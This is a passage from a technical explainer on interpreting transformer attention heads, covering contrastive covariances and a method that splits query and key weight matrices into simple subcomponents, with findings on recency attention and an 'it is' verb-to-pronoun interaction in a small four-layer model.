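In their example, identity contributed more than order, and the remainder was visible for each token. If the two sets of directions overlap, the result depends on which part one removes first, because that part's measured contribution includes the overlap.

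Contrastive covariances need no autoencoder. They use real activations, so they account for typical magnitudes, and they also handle row constants correctly. But researchers must already suspect which property the head responds to and be able to write examples that vary only that property. For example, researchers would not have thought to test the country-city head for a Zambia feature at the word "a".

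### Splitting the weights themselves

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix directly into a sum of many simple matrices, called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. The subcomponents are trained so that the model needs only a few of them on any given text, and so that removing the others does little harm, even when an adversary chooses which to remove and by how much.

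They applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. In its attention layer 1 (counting from 0), 15 subcomponents of the query matrix and 48 of the key matrix were in use. Multiplying the two sums gives

$$W_{QK} = \sum_c \sum_{c'} v_c\, \big(u_c^T\, u_{c'}\big)\, v_{c'}^T$$

where $v$ is the direction that a subcomponent reads and $u$ the one it writes. There are only $15 \times 48 = 720$ pairs for each head. Because the model uses rotary position encoding, each pair's strength also varies with the distance between source and destination. The number of subcomponents depends less on the researchers' choices than the size of an autoencoder dictionary does. Across the whole model, between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use even when the researchers allowed eight times as many in the largest run as in the smallest.

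To compare heads, Bushnaq and colleagues subtract each head's average strength from its entries and divide by their standard deviation. This removes differences in scale between heads, which affect how sharp the attention is. They say these differences are irrelevant because each head has its own softmax, but a softmax cancels only constants added to a whole row. The standardised numbers therefore show which pairs stand out within a head, not how strongly that head attends. The numbers also don't account for how active the subcomponents typically are, so the researchers use a second measure, with real activations, to study a particular text.

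The subcomponents make it easier to see behaviours that several heads share. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each needed on more than 96% of tokens, together make most heads in the layer attend to recent tokens. Their interaction is strongest at short distances. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention in every head that showed it, while removing others had no clear effect. Someone who studied the heads separately would probably have attributed the behaviour to the head that attends most to the previous token.

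Another interaction resembles the first half of a skip-trigram. A query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remain", and a key subcomponent responds to "it". Their interaction, mostly in one head, makes the verb attend back to "it", as in "it is" or "it seems". The query subcomponent is active on most such verbs, but it has an effect only when a matching key is present, so it usually has none after "he" or "they". A second key subcomponent works similarly for "there" and "here", and to some extent for "it".

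This interaction also has a fault much like the "keep … in → bay" bug. The verb often attends to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence. The two subcomponents detect which words are present and how far apart they are, but not whether they are grammatically related. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the layer may be too early, or the model too small, for a better detector.

For the OV circuit, the researchers looked for value subcomponents that tend to be needed when a given key subcomponent is. Four value subcomponents most often accompany both the "it" and the "there" subcomponents. This connects what the heads move with where they attend, but only through co-occurrence. In the attention analysis, they don't trace the information to particular output tokens.

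Dividing the weights in this way leaves far fewer pairs and no longer treats each head as a separate unit. Sources still compete, because the pairs add up to a score that goes through a softmax. Some heads attend only to nearby punctuation even though the relevant pair also favours more distant punctuation, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that such competition is the reason. Interference probably remains too. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread study, multiplying subcomponents of successive layers together will produce large weights that do nothing useful, much as multiplying features does.
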